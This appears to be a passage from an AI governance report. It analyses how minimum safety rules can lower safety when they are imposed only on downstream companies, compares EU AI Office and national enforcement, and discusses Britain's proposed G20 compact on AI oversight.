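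In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, the companies split it equally, and adding an amount x costs x². With no rule, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway and still makes a small profit. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4:

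| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one slightly above 0.5 raises it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and both profits at once. Each company wants the other to invest more but cannot trust it to, and the rule requires both to do so. This may be one reason companies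 sometimes ask for regulation.

The proofs cover a version in which safety is a single number. Laufer and colleagues also simulated cases where companies trade safety against performance, and found the same effect in many of them. A more important assumption for frontier AI is that the developer already invests in safety before the rule is introduced. In the simple version, it does so because customers pay for safety. Customers may pay for a chatbot that gives accurate medical advice, but few will pay extra for one that cannot help a stranger build a weapon. A developer that spent nothing on that risk would have nothing to cut. The economic model also assumes that the specialist can make up for the developer's missing work, but a company that rents access to an AI model cannot secure its weights.

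The result is therefore a stronger warning about everyday harms than about catastrophes. The three state laws avoid the problem because they regulate the developer. Britain has come closer to the harmful arrangement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain asked existing regulators to govern companies' use of AI but did not regulate the technology itself. The EU could create a small version of this arrangement if it let developers use an exclusion clause to pass their duties to a customer.

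### The AI Office and national authorities

The EU avoids the choice between a floor and a ceiling for general-purpose models by having one rulebook and one enforcer. The Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive power over the providers of these models. It can demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, appoint outside experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers, and companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's provider.

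National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other duties, such as those for recruitment software and toys. A company cannot choose a lenient authority for these products, because the authority in any country where it sells them can investigate. If that authority restricts a product, it notifies the other countries, which must take similar measures unless someone objects within three months. If someone does, the Commission decides. This should work better than the GDPR's one-stop shop, under which other authorities had to wait for Ireland's to act, but it depends on at least one authority having the staff and the will to investigate.

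Under the EU's central supervision, a developer cannot choose a lenient regulator for its models, but if the AI Office is slow, understaffed or under political pressure, no national authority can act in its place. In American banking, federal examiners were tougher than state examiners of the same banks, so a second enforcer can make up for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general would give the United States some of that protection, but the EU's model rules have no equivalent.

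### Britain's proposed compact

Neither Congress nor the Commission can write rules for every country where a developer might train a model. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would reach most of the places with the chips to train a frontier model.

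Three of these subjects (incidents, risk disclosure and independent checks) overlap with areas where *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* found strong benefits from cooperation. The announced plan does not mention reporting by compute providers, which would do most to expose training that had moved to another jurisdiction. G20 commitments are usually political rather than legally binding, so a government that broke one would face criticism but no penalty. The British government's 2024 promise to regulate the most powerful models is not yet law either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.
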